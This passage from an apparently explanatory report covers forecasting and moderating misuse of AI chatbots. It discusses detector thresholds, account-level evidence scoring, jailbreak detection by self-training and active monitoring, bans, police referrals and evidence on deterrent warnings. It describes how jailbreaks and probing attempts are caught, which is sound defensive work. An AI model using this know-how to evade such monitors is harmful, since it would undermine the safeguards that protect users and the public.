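| Probing also spreads | 72,000 | 95,700 | 75% | 6.6 |
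| A surge of publicity | 150,000 | 179,400 | 83% | 4.0 |

Growth in users adds monitoring work but doesn't change the threshold, because harmless messages grow as fast as misuse attempts. The threshold halves when the share of messages that are misuse doubles.

The company should change the threshold only when random samples show that the base rate of misuse has changed. If it relied on the number of flags, it could keep lowering the threshold needlessly, because each reduction produces more flags, which look like more misuse.

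Detector scores can also mislead if the training data contained far more misuse than real traffic does. In Piet and colleagues' dataset, about one message in six is a jailbreak, compared with one in 667 for the chatbot in the running example. A score that means a 50% chance of misuse in their dataset would mean less than a 1% chance on the chatbot.

Each type of harm needs its own bar, because types differ in how common requests are and how serious mistakes are. If missing a request for a swear word is no worse than a false alarm, the bar for swearing would be 666 even if all 30,000 attempts were about swearing. Requests for help with a poison are much rarer, which raises the bar, but missing one could lead to deaths, which lowers it.

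### When reviewers can't keep up

The cost rule assumes that reviewers can handle every flag. Suppose the company's reviewers can read 50,000 messages a week. That is just enough when there are 30,000 attempts, but with 72,000, about 46,000 flags would go unread. Under the cost rule, the company should lower the threshold, but the shortage of reviewers forces it to raise the threshold instead. Each false alarm now takes time to read and also keeps reviewers from reading a message that might have been worse.

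No threshold can solve this completely, because even a perfect detector would leave 22,000 attempts unread. The company could hire more reviewers, but hiring takes time, so it needs the forecast early. It could also block mild requests automatically and have reviewers check only a random sample of them.

A more accurate detector helps too. OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026. In early tests, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. The article's other figure, that flagged images were twice as likely to be abusive, is the same result stated differently, since precision rises by a factor of 1.9 if 52 flags contain as many abusive images as 100 did before.

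While the shortage lasts, reviewers should start with the messages where the chance of misuse times the possible harm is highest. A message with a 5% chance of being about a poison may deserve attention before one that is certainly about a swear word.

### Judging accounts instead of messages

A single flag is weak evidence that a user is attempting misuse. If the detector's mistakes are independent, a harmless user who sends 20 messages a week has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm that week. In the week with 72,000 attempts, the company would flag about 23,300 harmless accounts alongside 24,000 probers. Almost half of the flagged accounts would be harmless, even though 75% of the flagged messages were attempts. Over 20 weeks, a third of harmless users would get at least one false alarm.

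The company could wait for two flags in the same week. Only about 220 harmless accounts would then qualify, but the rule would miss about half of the probers, who make just one attempt a week.

A better method is to add up evidence from every message, including those too mild to flag. Suppose 20% of a prober's messages are borderline, compared with 2% of a harmless user's. A borderline message then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and a clean one has a ratio of 80% ÷ 98%, or about 0.82. The account's score adds the base-10 logarithms of these ratios, so each borderline message adds 1 point and each clean one subtracts about 0.09. If 1% of users are probers, an account starts at log₁₀(1 ÷ 99), or about −2. At zero, the account is equally likely to belong to a prober or a harmless user.

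| Message | Type | Running total | Chance that the user is a prober |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | −2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | Borderline | −1.00 | 9% |
| 2 | Clean | −1.08 | 8% |
| 3 | Clean | −1.17 | 6% |
| 4 | Borderline | −0.17 | 40% |
| 5 | Clean | −0.26 | 35% |
| 6 | Borderline | 0.74 | 85% |

If the company reviews accounts whose total passes zero, it will review this one after the sixth message. If the forecast is that 2% of users are probers, the account's total starts at −1.69 and passes zero after the fourth message.

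If the likelihood ratios are right, a harmless account's combined ratio has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99, the level needed here, even with a check after every message, however many the user sends. Among 990,000 harmless users, that could still mean false alarms for 10,000 people.

The method fails badly when messages are related. A novelist might send three borderline messages in a row about the same murder scene. Adding 1 point for each gives a 91% chance that the novelist is a prober. But someone who has asked one question about a murder scene will probably ask another, whatever their intentions. If a harmless user does so 80% of the time and a prober 90%, the second and third messages each have a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and the real chance is 11%. A simple precaution is to count only the most suspicious message in each conversation, although this underestimates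 the chance that a user who asks for several different forbidden things is a prober.

A long clean history can also hide later misuse. After 400 clean messages, an account's total would be 35 points below its starting level, and a thief who took over the account could send dozens of borderline messages before anyone noticed. The company can prevent this by never letting the total fall below its starting level, but the 1-in-99 limit on false alarms would no longer apply, because every return to the starting level gives a harmless user another chance of a false alarm.

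Researchers are now testing monitors that consider many messages together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that detectors that judge one prompt at a time can miss misuse spread over several requests, and that monitors that follow all of a user's requests show promise. The monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) are language models that give a new score after each message. One version reads all the user's requests so far, and another also reads the replies. Including earlier requests should help with the novelist, because the monitor scores the second question in light of the first. It also takes more computing, since a monitor that rereads the conversation from the start after each of 20 messages reads 210 messages in total.

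All of these methods depend on knowing which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that effective monitoring needs something like reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

### Keeping the detector up to date

Retraining a detector on fresh examples normally requires people to label them. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method called *self-training*, in which the detector labels each week's messages itself and then learns from those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a detector retrained on human labels for every message. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% on average. At 72,000 attempts a week, the self-trained detector would miss about 200, while the one that was never retrained would miss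 about 3,000.

The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly and the detector started with a full month of human labels. With only one week of labels, it couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining. Monthly retraining caught 95.6%, about the same as no retraining (95.5%). Retraining only on the messages with the least certain predictions, to save money, used half the data but left the detector slightly worse than one that was never retrained.

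Self-training can't be expected to catch a completely new kind of attack. If the detector misses the attack, it labels it harmless and then learns from its own mistake. For this problem, Piet and colleagues developed *active monitoring*, which tests what a suspicious prompt does instead of how it is worded:

1. Software picks out prompts that received a harmful reply.
2. A language model separates the forbidden request from the text around it.
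3. The system puts ten other forbidden requests, each about a different type of harm, into the same text and sends them to a test model.
4. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the text is probably a reusable jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies. It also caught 51% of one type of machine-generated attack and 79% of another, both of which the retrained detector mostly missed. But its 1% false positive rate would produce about 240,000 false alarms in a week of 24 million messages. A company could run it on a sample of messages, have analysts check the results, and add any new jailbreaks to the detector's training data. It would still miss attacks that work for only one request, because step 3 tests whether an attack also works for other requests.

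### Blocking, warning, suspending and banning

A wrongly blocked reply is a nuisance, but a wrongful ban can cost someone years of work. The cost rule therefore gives a different threshold for each action. In terms of probability, the company should act when the chance of misuse is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). With some invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly : cost of wrongly doing nothing | Minimum chance of misuse |
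|---|---|---|
| Send to human review | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Block a reply | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Warn the user | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Suspend for 24 hours | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Ban permanently | 19 : 1 | 95% |

The chance refers to one message for blocking and to the account for the last three. The thresholds should be lower for more serious harms.

AI companies describe a similar range of actions without giving probabilities. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, restrictions and termination, with the choice depending partly on severity and repeat violations. For requests that sexualise children, Technopolis News reports that ChatGPT now shows a warning and immediately suspends the account for 24 hours, and that repeat offenders risk permanent removal. The response will be more gradual when a user seems fixated on violence. ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may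 pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). Attempts don't have to succeed to have consequences. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that users can lose access for circumventing safeguards.

It can be hard to decide what counts as one account, because many businesses build products on an AI model through a single account that may serve thousands of people. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to such customers depend on violations across the whole account. A company should probably set thresholds for both the number of violations and their share of traffic. A threshold based only on the number would eventually flag every large customer, while one based only on the share could miss a few dangerous users of a popular product.

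The number of suspicious things a user does can also be a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. One state-sponsored operation used 30, a similar number to many medium-risk attackers, but received the maximum risk score because the model carried out most of the attack itself. What attackers used AI for and how much of the attack they automated were better signs of danger.

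In the same study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the share could also have risen because Anthropic changed what it detected or investigated. The study included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so these figures don't give a reliable growth rate for severity among all users.

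### Referring users to the police

Referring a user to the police is a separate decision from banning them, because it depends on whether somebody is in danger rather than on whether the user broke the company's rules. A user who has certainly asked for forbidden erotica may be no danger to anyone, while a 10% chance that someone is planning a murder could justify a call to the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software flags an account or conversation and trained staff then read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Most bans, even for violence, involve only the company and the user. Anthropic also treats banning a user and informing the authorities as separate decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic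 details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case it described in September 2026, but shared information with the authorities only where appropriate.

In the best-known case of a ban without a police referral, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada who later committed a school shooting. OpenAI's software flagged the user for violent content in June 2025, and human reviewers examined the account. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that employees discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided that the account didn't meet the threshold for a referral. The shooting, in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, was one of the worst school shootings in Canadian history.

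O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning in the shooter's account. OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, method and time, and it would now refer that account. It had found the shooter's second account only after the police released the shooter's name. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return and would regularly review the thresholds for automatic flags.

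The detector had worked in this case, so a lower threshold for flagging messages wouldn't have changed the outcome. The decision depended on the threshold for referring users to the police. Setting that threshold very low could send many harmless people to the police, and the letter doesn't include an estimate of how many the new criteria would refer. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that reviewers would refer 90% of these people and 0.01% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, they would refer 90 people who were planning attacks and about 10,000 who weren't.

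OpenAI said in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post gives no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter, so the number can't show whether threats are growing or how many referrals were justified. It is far smaller than the 126,597 child-safety reports that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists for the first half of 2026, but the two counts use very different thresholds. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, whereas a referral about violence depends on the company's judgement.

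A referral can have serious consequences for the person reported. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's own examples, a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators may have lacked the context they needed to tell whether the messages were a plan or part of a story.

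### Wrongful flags and privacy

Appeals give some idea of how often companies ban the wrong people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. The successful appeals equal 0.4% of bans and 10.6% of appeals. The true share of wrongful bans could be well above 0.4%, because many people never appeal. It may be below 10.6%, since people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

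Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, when only 4% of appeals succeeded. The higher success rate in 2026 could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it handled appeals more generously. The number of bans is also hard to interpret. It rose almost eightfold in six months, from the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported in January for the second half of 2025, but misuse needn't have grown as much. Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as being created in a country it doesn't serve.

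A company can better measure how often it wrongly bans users by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of bans without knowing the first reviewer's decision. If 30 bans in a sample of 1,000 were wrong, the rate is about 3%, give or take 1 percentage point. The company should do the same with dismissed cases to learn how often it misses real misuse.

Even if a flag leads to no action, a stranger may have read a private conversation about someone's health or marriage. Estimates of the harm from false alarms should include this loss of privacy. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information and work in secure systems. Its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows it to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Neither safeguard prevents the first reviewer from seeing the conversation.

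Reading a flagged message in context protects users from wrongful bans but exposes more of their private messages. If reviewers read all 20 of the week's messages from each of the 23,300 harmless accounts flagged in the example, they would read 466,000 messages. Instead, they could read the flagged message first and open the rest only if that one was unclear. If the flagged message were enough to clear nine accounts in ten, they would read about 68,000.

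## Whether visible accountability cues reduce misuse

Blocking, suspending and banning come after a user has sent a message. A company can also try to prevent attempts by showing users an accountability cue, such as a notice that staff read flagged conversations. If the cue kept even a third of probers from starting, reviewers would have fewer flags to read and would open fewer private conversations. Because a notice is easy to add, a forecaster may assume too readily that it works.

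Some cues probably reduce misuse, but the vaguest ones mostly don't. Two well-known appeals to conscience failed when researchers repeated the experiments. Promises about one specific act have worked somewhat better. Warnings that name a consequence have worked best, though mainly on people who hadn't yet done anything wrong and weren't very determined. All this evidence comes from exams, games and decoy websites or computers, not AI services.

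### Moral reminders and signatures

The mildest cue reminds people of their values without threatening anything. In an experiment that Mazar, Amir and Ariely published in 2008, people solved puzzles and had a reason and an opportunity to exaggerate their scores. Beforehand, some recalled the Ten Commandments and others recalled ten books they had read in high school. The first group reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles on average. The researchers theorized that many people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that the reminder made it harder to cheat and keep that self-image.

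Other laboratories later repeated the experiment under a shared, preregistered plan. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* covered 19 replications and 4,674 people in its main analysis. Those who recalled the commandments reported solving 0.11 more puzzles, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even a reduction of 0.09 would be only a sixteenth of the original effect. A chatbot that greets users with "Please use me responsibly" relies on the same idea, so a forecaster should assume that the greeting makes no difference.

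A 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a statement of truthfulness at the top instead of the bottom. It described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers who reported their mileage. Governments around the world tried to apply the finding.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports no such effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people. The team, which by then included all five researchers behind the 2012 paper, also repeated the first of the original experiments with 1,235 people and again found no effect. They also noticed a problem in the insurance data. Before the study began, the cars of customers who signed at the bottom had travelled about 15,000 miles further on average than the other group's, a gap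 that random assignment of so many customers would almost never produce. FORRT's *RETRACTED*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the 2012 paper as retracted.

These experiments mostly compared two positions for a signature, so they provide little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. But a company has no reason to expect less probing if it moves its terms of use from the end of the sign-up form to the beginning.

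### Pictures of eyes

Another simple cue is a picture of eyes, which is supposed to make people feel watched. In the best-known experiment, people paid substantially more into an honesty box for coffee when the wall behind it displayed photocopied eyes instead of flowers. A chatbot's designer could easily put an eye in the corner of the screen.

Fradera (2016) reports in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity* that images of watching eyes had no reliable effect on generosity in two meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues. One covered how much people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,700 participants. The other covered whether they gave anything at all, in 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants.

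Probing is more like dropping litter than being ungenerous. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that pictures of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. If 10 in 100 people would normally drop litter, 6 or 7 would do so in front of such a picture. However, the experiments averaged only about 136 participants, and small experiments with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the 35% figure may be too high. Dear and colleagues also mention reviews in which security cameras reduced crime by only 16%. It would be surprising if a picture of eyes deterred people more than a camera that can identify them, although the two figures cover different kinds of behaviour.

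Nettle, one of the researchers behind the coffee experiment, thinks critics have dismissed it unfairly. His *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* points out that most of the failed experiments used artificial money games whose players, unlike the coffee drinkers, knew that researchers were observing them. He expects images of eyes to improve behavior only in real situations where few other people are around and most people wouldn't already behave well. He knows of no attempt to repeat the coffee experiment directly.

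That defence of the coffee experiment is fair, but it gives little reason to expect that a picture of an eye on a chatbot's screen would reduce misuse. Chatbot users are usually alone and don't think they are in an experiment, but most already behave well. In the running example, 99% of users make no probing attempts in a given week. Nettle says that a subtle cue can't easily improve on a high rate of good behaviour. A forecaster should therefore assume that pictures of eyes have no effect until a test on the service finds one.

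### Promises about a specific act

Asking people to promise honesty has worked better than reminding them of it, but the wording matters. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task and then reported their own earnings, which the researchers taxed at 35% for the benefit of the Red Cross. Anyone who under-reported kept more money. Ten of the oaths significantly raised the share of tax that people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The results for no oath and five of the 21 oaths were:

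| What people promised or acknowledged | Share of tax paid | People who reported dishonestly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To be honest, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| To be honest, because they are an honest person | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| That misreporting is forbidden, and to be honest | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To report their income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |

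The two most effective oaths in the study named the exact behaviour or stated that misreporting was forbidden. Appeals to trust or character achieved little. IESE Business School, where one of the researchers works, suggests this may be because nobody else could see what participants did. A chat with an AI model is usually private too. For the homework helper, a pupil's promise not to ask for swear words would probably work better than a promise to be a good member of the school community.

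Some participants may have thought under-reporting was part of the game until they took an oath. If so, the oath worked by clarifying the rules rather than by strengthening their conscience. Clarifying the rules could still reduce misuse of a chatbot, since some users have never read them.

The best result of 21 is also likely to be partly luck. After Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for this, the most effective oath had a small effect of 0.17 standard deviations. People who retyped this oath paid 92.4% of their tax, compared with 86.9% for those who only ticked a box. But across all 21 oaths, the benefit of retyping did not vary significantly from one oath to another, so this gap may also be partly luck. Participants also faced temptation within minutes of taking the oath, whereas a promise at sign-up would have to influence users for months.

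### Warnings that name a consequence

*Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) compared an honour code with a warning in online exams for engineering students in India. Unlike an honour code, which relies on students wanting to keep their word, a warning gives them a practical reason not to cheat. The researchers randomly gave students no extra instructions, an honour code, or a warning that listed consequences such as a suspended course account. Students who received the honour code or warning had to type out a sentence from it, to make sure they read it.

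The researchers looked for copied answers and also set a trap. They put the exam questions on a website that came up first if a student searched for a question's exact words. The site had a button for showing the answer, but clicking it never revealed one.

In the first exam, 34% of students without extra instructions cheated, compared with 25% of those with the honour code and 15% of those with the warning. The difference between the honour code group and the group without extra instructions could have been due to chance, and the honour code had no detectable effect in a second exam. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues suggest that people take promises on websites less seriously than promises on paper. They mention a study in which only 5% of participants said they read the terms of service when downloading software.

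The warning also roughly halved cheating in the second exam, but there were so few students that this result fell just short of statistical significance. In a separate experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the warning again cut cheating by about half.

These figures include only the cheating that the researchers detected. A student who had read the warning had more reason to search on a phone, which the researchers couldn't trace, or to reword a copied answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from students hiding their cheating better. A chatbot company could similarly mistake a drop in flags for a drop in misuse if probers responded to a warning by disguising their requests.

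Two Australian experiments came closer to misuse of an AI service, because participants were looking for forbidden or dubious sexual material and did not know they were being studied. The researchers built a working fitness website for young men and placed fake advertisements on it. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime prevention programmes, describes the first experiment, which advertised "barely legal" pornography, a lawful substitute for child abuse material. Some people who clicked went straight to the pornography site's entrance page. Others first saw a full-screen warning, and one version said that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest.

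*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports the second experiment. This time, the advertisement promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a short animation in which a man uploads a picture and the police arrest him.

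| What people did | People compared | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated in the first online exam | 267 | 34% | 15% |
| Cheated in the second online exam | 131 | 26% | 13% |
| Tried to enter the "barely legal" site | 199 | 73% | 48% |
| Tried to enter the image-sharing site (text warning) | 279 | 60% | 43% |
| Tried to enter the image-sharing site (text and animation) | 351 | 60% | 38% |

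The samples were small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The arrest warning reduced attempts to enter by 25 percentage points, give or take about 13. The text warning on the image-sharing site reduced them by 17 points, give or take about 12. The animation was not significantly better than the text alone.

The warnings seem to have turned away the least determined people. Of the 177 people who saw the text warning, 98 continued to the entrance page, and 78% of those tried to enter, compared with 64% of people who reached that page without a warning. Those who ignored the warning were probably keener to begin with, which is another case of survivorship.

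It's less clear that fear of the police caused the difference. People in the comparison groups didn't have an extra page to click through, so some of those who saw a warning may have left because of the interruption. The researchers also couldn't see where people went next, and someone who turned back could have found another pornography site within a minute.

### Why similar warnings didn't stop hackers

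Warnings were much less effective in three experiments with computer intruders, which CrimeSolutions also summarises. Researchers at large American universities put decoy computers online for people to break into. Some intruders then saw a warning banner stating that the system was monitoring them, and in two of the experiments it also mentioned criminal penalties.

In the first experiment, which recorded 971 break-ins on 86 computers, the banner shortened visits but didn't make intruders leave immediately or come back less often. In the second, the banner had no effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions. In the third, which recorded 2,942 break-ins on 660 computers, intruders who saw the banner were just as likely as other intruders to enter commands on their first visit, and just as likely to return. CrimeSolutions rates the banners as ineffective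 and the pornography warnings as effective.

Timing may explain part of the contrast. The young men saw a warning before they had done anything illegal, but the intruders saw the banner after they had already broken in without consequence. The intruders were also more committed. In one of the experiments, a computer let them in only after 150 to 200 failed logins, while the young men had clicked on an advertisement, perhaps on a whim.

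Some of the intruders were probably programs, which the threat of prison can't deter. In the third experiment, 55% of the break-ins were followed by no commands, as we would expect if software was just testing passwords. Human intruders may also have doubted that a university could find them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

Some chatbot users, such as a pupil who asks for a rude word out of boredom, resemble the men who clicked on the advertisement. Others, such as someone who pastes in a tenth jailbreak or runs a script that does so, are more like the intruders. Because users of the second kind make many attempts each, a warning may stop many of the people who probe a chatbot without stopping many of the attempts.

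In the running example, 10,000 probers make 30,000 attempts a week, and the gamma-Poisson model implies that about 4,500 of the probers make only one attempt. Suppose a warning stops a third of these one-time probers, about the same proportion as in the Australian experiments, and has no effect on anyone else. The number of probers falls by 15%, to 8,500, but the number of attempts falls by only 5%, to 28,500. Attempts per prober rise from 3 to about 3.4, which an analyst could mistake for escalation.

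### Warnings and suspensions on AI services

No published trial appears to have shown a warning to a random group of chatbot users and counted their later attempts at misuse. AI companies warn users, but the figures they publish, such as Anthropic's counts of bans and appeals, can't show how many users stopped after a warning.

The closest measurement comes from Kireyev's study of chatbot logs, where an ordinary refusal made users less likely to continue the conversation in about half of the groups with enough data. The Australian experiments compared a warning with no message at all. Users already learn from a refusal that they have asked for something forbidden, so adding a warning to it may have less effect than those experiments suggest.

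Suspensions are even harder to evaluate because they can reduce attempts both by deterring users and by locking them out. ChatGPT now suspends users for 24 hours if they ask for sexual content about children. Someone who makes one such request every day would make six in the week of a suspension instead of seven, even if the suspension did not deter them. To measure deterrence, the company would have to look at what users did after they regained access.

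Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October and in force from 12 November, adds a rule against abusive behaviour towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the rule as banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". It doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or model testing. The rule isn't really aimed at probing, which involves asking for forbidden output. Someone who insults Claude for an hour breaks it even if they never ask for such output, while a polite request for a burglary plan is a probing attempt that this rule doesn't cover.

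The main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans. Ending a conversation is mild compared with the arrest or suspension in the experiments. The rule's effect would also be hard to measure by comparing attempts before and after 12 November, because the same update added examples and clarified rules on influence operations, weapons and surveillance. Reviewers following the new wording might count different requests as violations.

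The experiments suggest that a warning should appear just before the act, name the act, and name a consequence that the company will impose. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues deliberately threatened only penalties that they could enforce. When a user uploads a photo of a person, for example, an image service could warn that sexualised edits of real people are forbidden and lead to a suspension. If the service didn't suspend anyone, users would probably learn to ignore the message. Elon Musk's public warning about illegal images on Grok also named consequences, but the surge continued.

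### Identity checks

An identity check can make a threat of suspension more believable. A suspended prober who might otherwise open another account within minutes would need another person's documents or a different service. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone feeling watched, so the failed experiments with images of eyes and reminders aren't evidence against it.

The evidence for a broader deterrent effect is weak. South Korea's real-name rule didn't clearly reduce malicious posts, and much of the drop in images generated by Grok after its paywall must have come from people losing access. Companies also can't assume that users who accept an identity check are harmless, because a determined prober may be willing to show a passport and someone with an embarrassing medical question may leave.

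Even a small extra demand can drive many people away. In their Mechanical Turk experiment, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues initially asked some participants to record themselves reading the honour code aloud. Of these, 79% quit before finishing, compared with 22% in the other groups. The researchers stopped asking for recordings after nine days because they were losing too many workers. Mechanical Turk workers can easily find another task, just as chatbot users can find another chatbot, though people might accept more inconvenience for a service they value highly.

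Suppose an identity check drives away half of the 10,000 weekly probers in the running example and 10% of the 990,000 harmless users. Attempts would fall from 30,000 to 15,000 if the probers who left were as active as those who stayed, but the company would lose 99,000 harmless users, or about 20 for every prober who left. That might be acceptable for a model that can help design a virus, but not for a homework helper whose worst problem is swearing. A company that offers both kinds of feature could ask for identification only when someone tries to use the dangerous one.

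### Whether laws deter users

A criminal law threatens a more serious penalty than any company can impose, but it deters users only if they believe someone will enforce it. The best available test of this is a study of three forums after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and the deepfake website MrDeepfakes closed.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated these increases over the activity they would otherwise have expected:

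| Forum | What they counted | Extra posts per week |
|---|---|---|
| A large pornography forum | Posts in its deepfake section | 737 |
| A pornographic image site | Posts with the label "AI-generated" | 103 |
| 4chan | Posts on a board for adult requests | 3,294 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% were requests for fake sexual images, often of girlfriends, co-workers or classmates. Publishing such images is a crime.

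The three results aren't equally strong. On the image site, posts labeled "Fakes" and "Celebrities" didn't change significantly, so some users may just have switched labels. On 4chan, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had only ten boards to compare, including the one for requests. That board would have had a one in ten chance of showing the most unusual result even if nothing had changed. 4chan had also been offline for eleven days shortly before the vote.

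Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that many users knew about the law but weren't deterred. The law may still have deterred some people, with a larger number of former users of the closed website taking their place.

The law may have influenced companies more than users. The deepfake website closed after a service provider cut it off, possibly because of the bill, and the image-generation site Civitai changed its policies in anticipation of the law. Similarly, after Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks, but advertising on foreign sites rose within months.

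A forecaster therefore shouldn't lower an estimate just because a new law has passed. If the law closes a permissive competitor, the forecaster may even need to raise the estimate, because that competitor's users will look for an alternative. On the large pornography forum, about 111 more people a week than expected started or resumed posting deepfakes. At an AI company, such an influx could show up as a jump in sign-ups with an unusually high share of probers.

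### The cost of warning people

Warnings may make some harmless users leave because they feel accused or watched. A company can keep more of these users by choosing who sees the warning. Suppose it shows one to all 1,000,000 users in the running example, and 1% of the harmless users leave. It would lose 9,900 harmless users and, on the earlier assumption about one-time probers, prevent 1,500 attempts.

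Alternatively, the company could warn users only after the detector flags a message. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 19,600 harmless users a week would see the warning. Even if 5% of them left because of it, the company would lose only about 1,000 users a week.

This warning would come too late for the 4,500 people who make a single attempt that week. But the other 5,500 probers together make 20,000 attempts after their first ones, so if the warning prevented 10% of these, it would prevent 2,000 attempts. Both the 5% and the 10% are guesses. The banner experiments are a reason to think the 10% is too high, since these probers have already started.

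Warnings also help someone probing the model learn what the detector can catch, because they can see which wordings trigger a warning and which don't. For serious harms, the company may therefore prefer to block the reply without explanation and review the account.

Some of the attempts that a warning prevents on one service will happen on another instead. A company forecasting its own workload can treat a prober who switches services as having stopped, but a fake nude picture does the same harm to the person in it whichever service produced it.

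For the forecast, we can reasonably assume that moral reminders, pictures of eyes and general promises to behave don't reduce misuse. We can also assume that a specific warning before the first attempt stops between zero and a third of one-time probers and has no effect on persistent ones. In the running example, that gives 28,500 to 30,000 attempts a week. The one-third figure is extrapolated from pornography websites, and the assumption about persistent probers is a guess based on hackers.

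## Testing an accountability cue on a live AI service

A company with enough users can replace these guesses with its own figures by running a randomised trial. It randomly selects which flagged users see a notice, then counts how many in each group try to misuse the model again. Social platforms have run similar trials on insults and sexual messages, and their results suggest how large an effect to expect.

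### Prompts and warnings on social platforms

In 2021, Twitter (now X) tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to post an offensive reply. It showed the draft again and let the user edit, delete or post it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports that users who got the prompt posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies over six weeks than a random group who never saw it.

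Other trials involved people who had already broken a rule or seemed likely to. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, set up small Twitter accounts and warned people who had used hateful language that they might be suspended, as someone they followed just had been. Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, studied Pigg Party, a Japanese app whose mostly young users chat through avatars. Software picked out users who behaved like people involved in sexual grooming, and a random group of them got a list of rules and a message that their way of playing might lead to trouble. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025), in *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, compared suspensions of different lengths on the gaming platform Roblox. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*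 (2026) briefly reports results for notifications combined with time-outs.

| Platform | What users got | People in the trial | Change in rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
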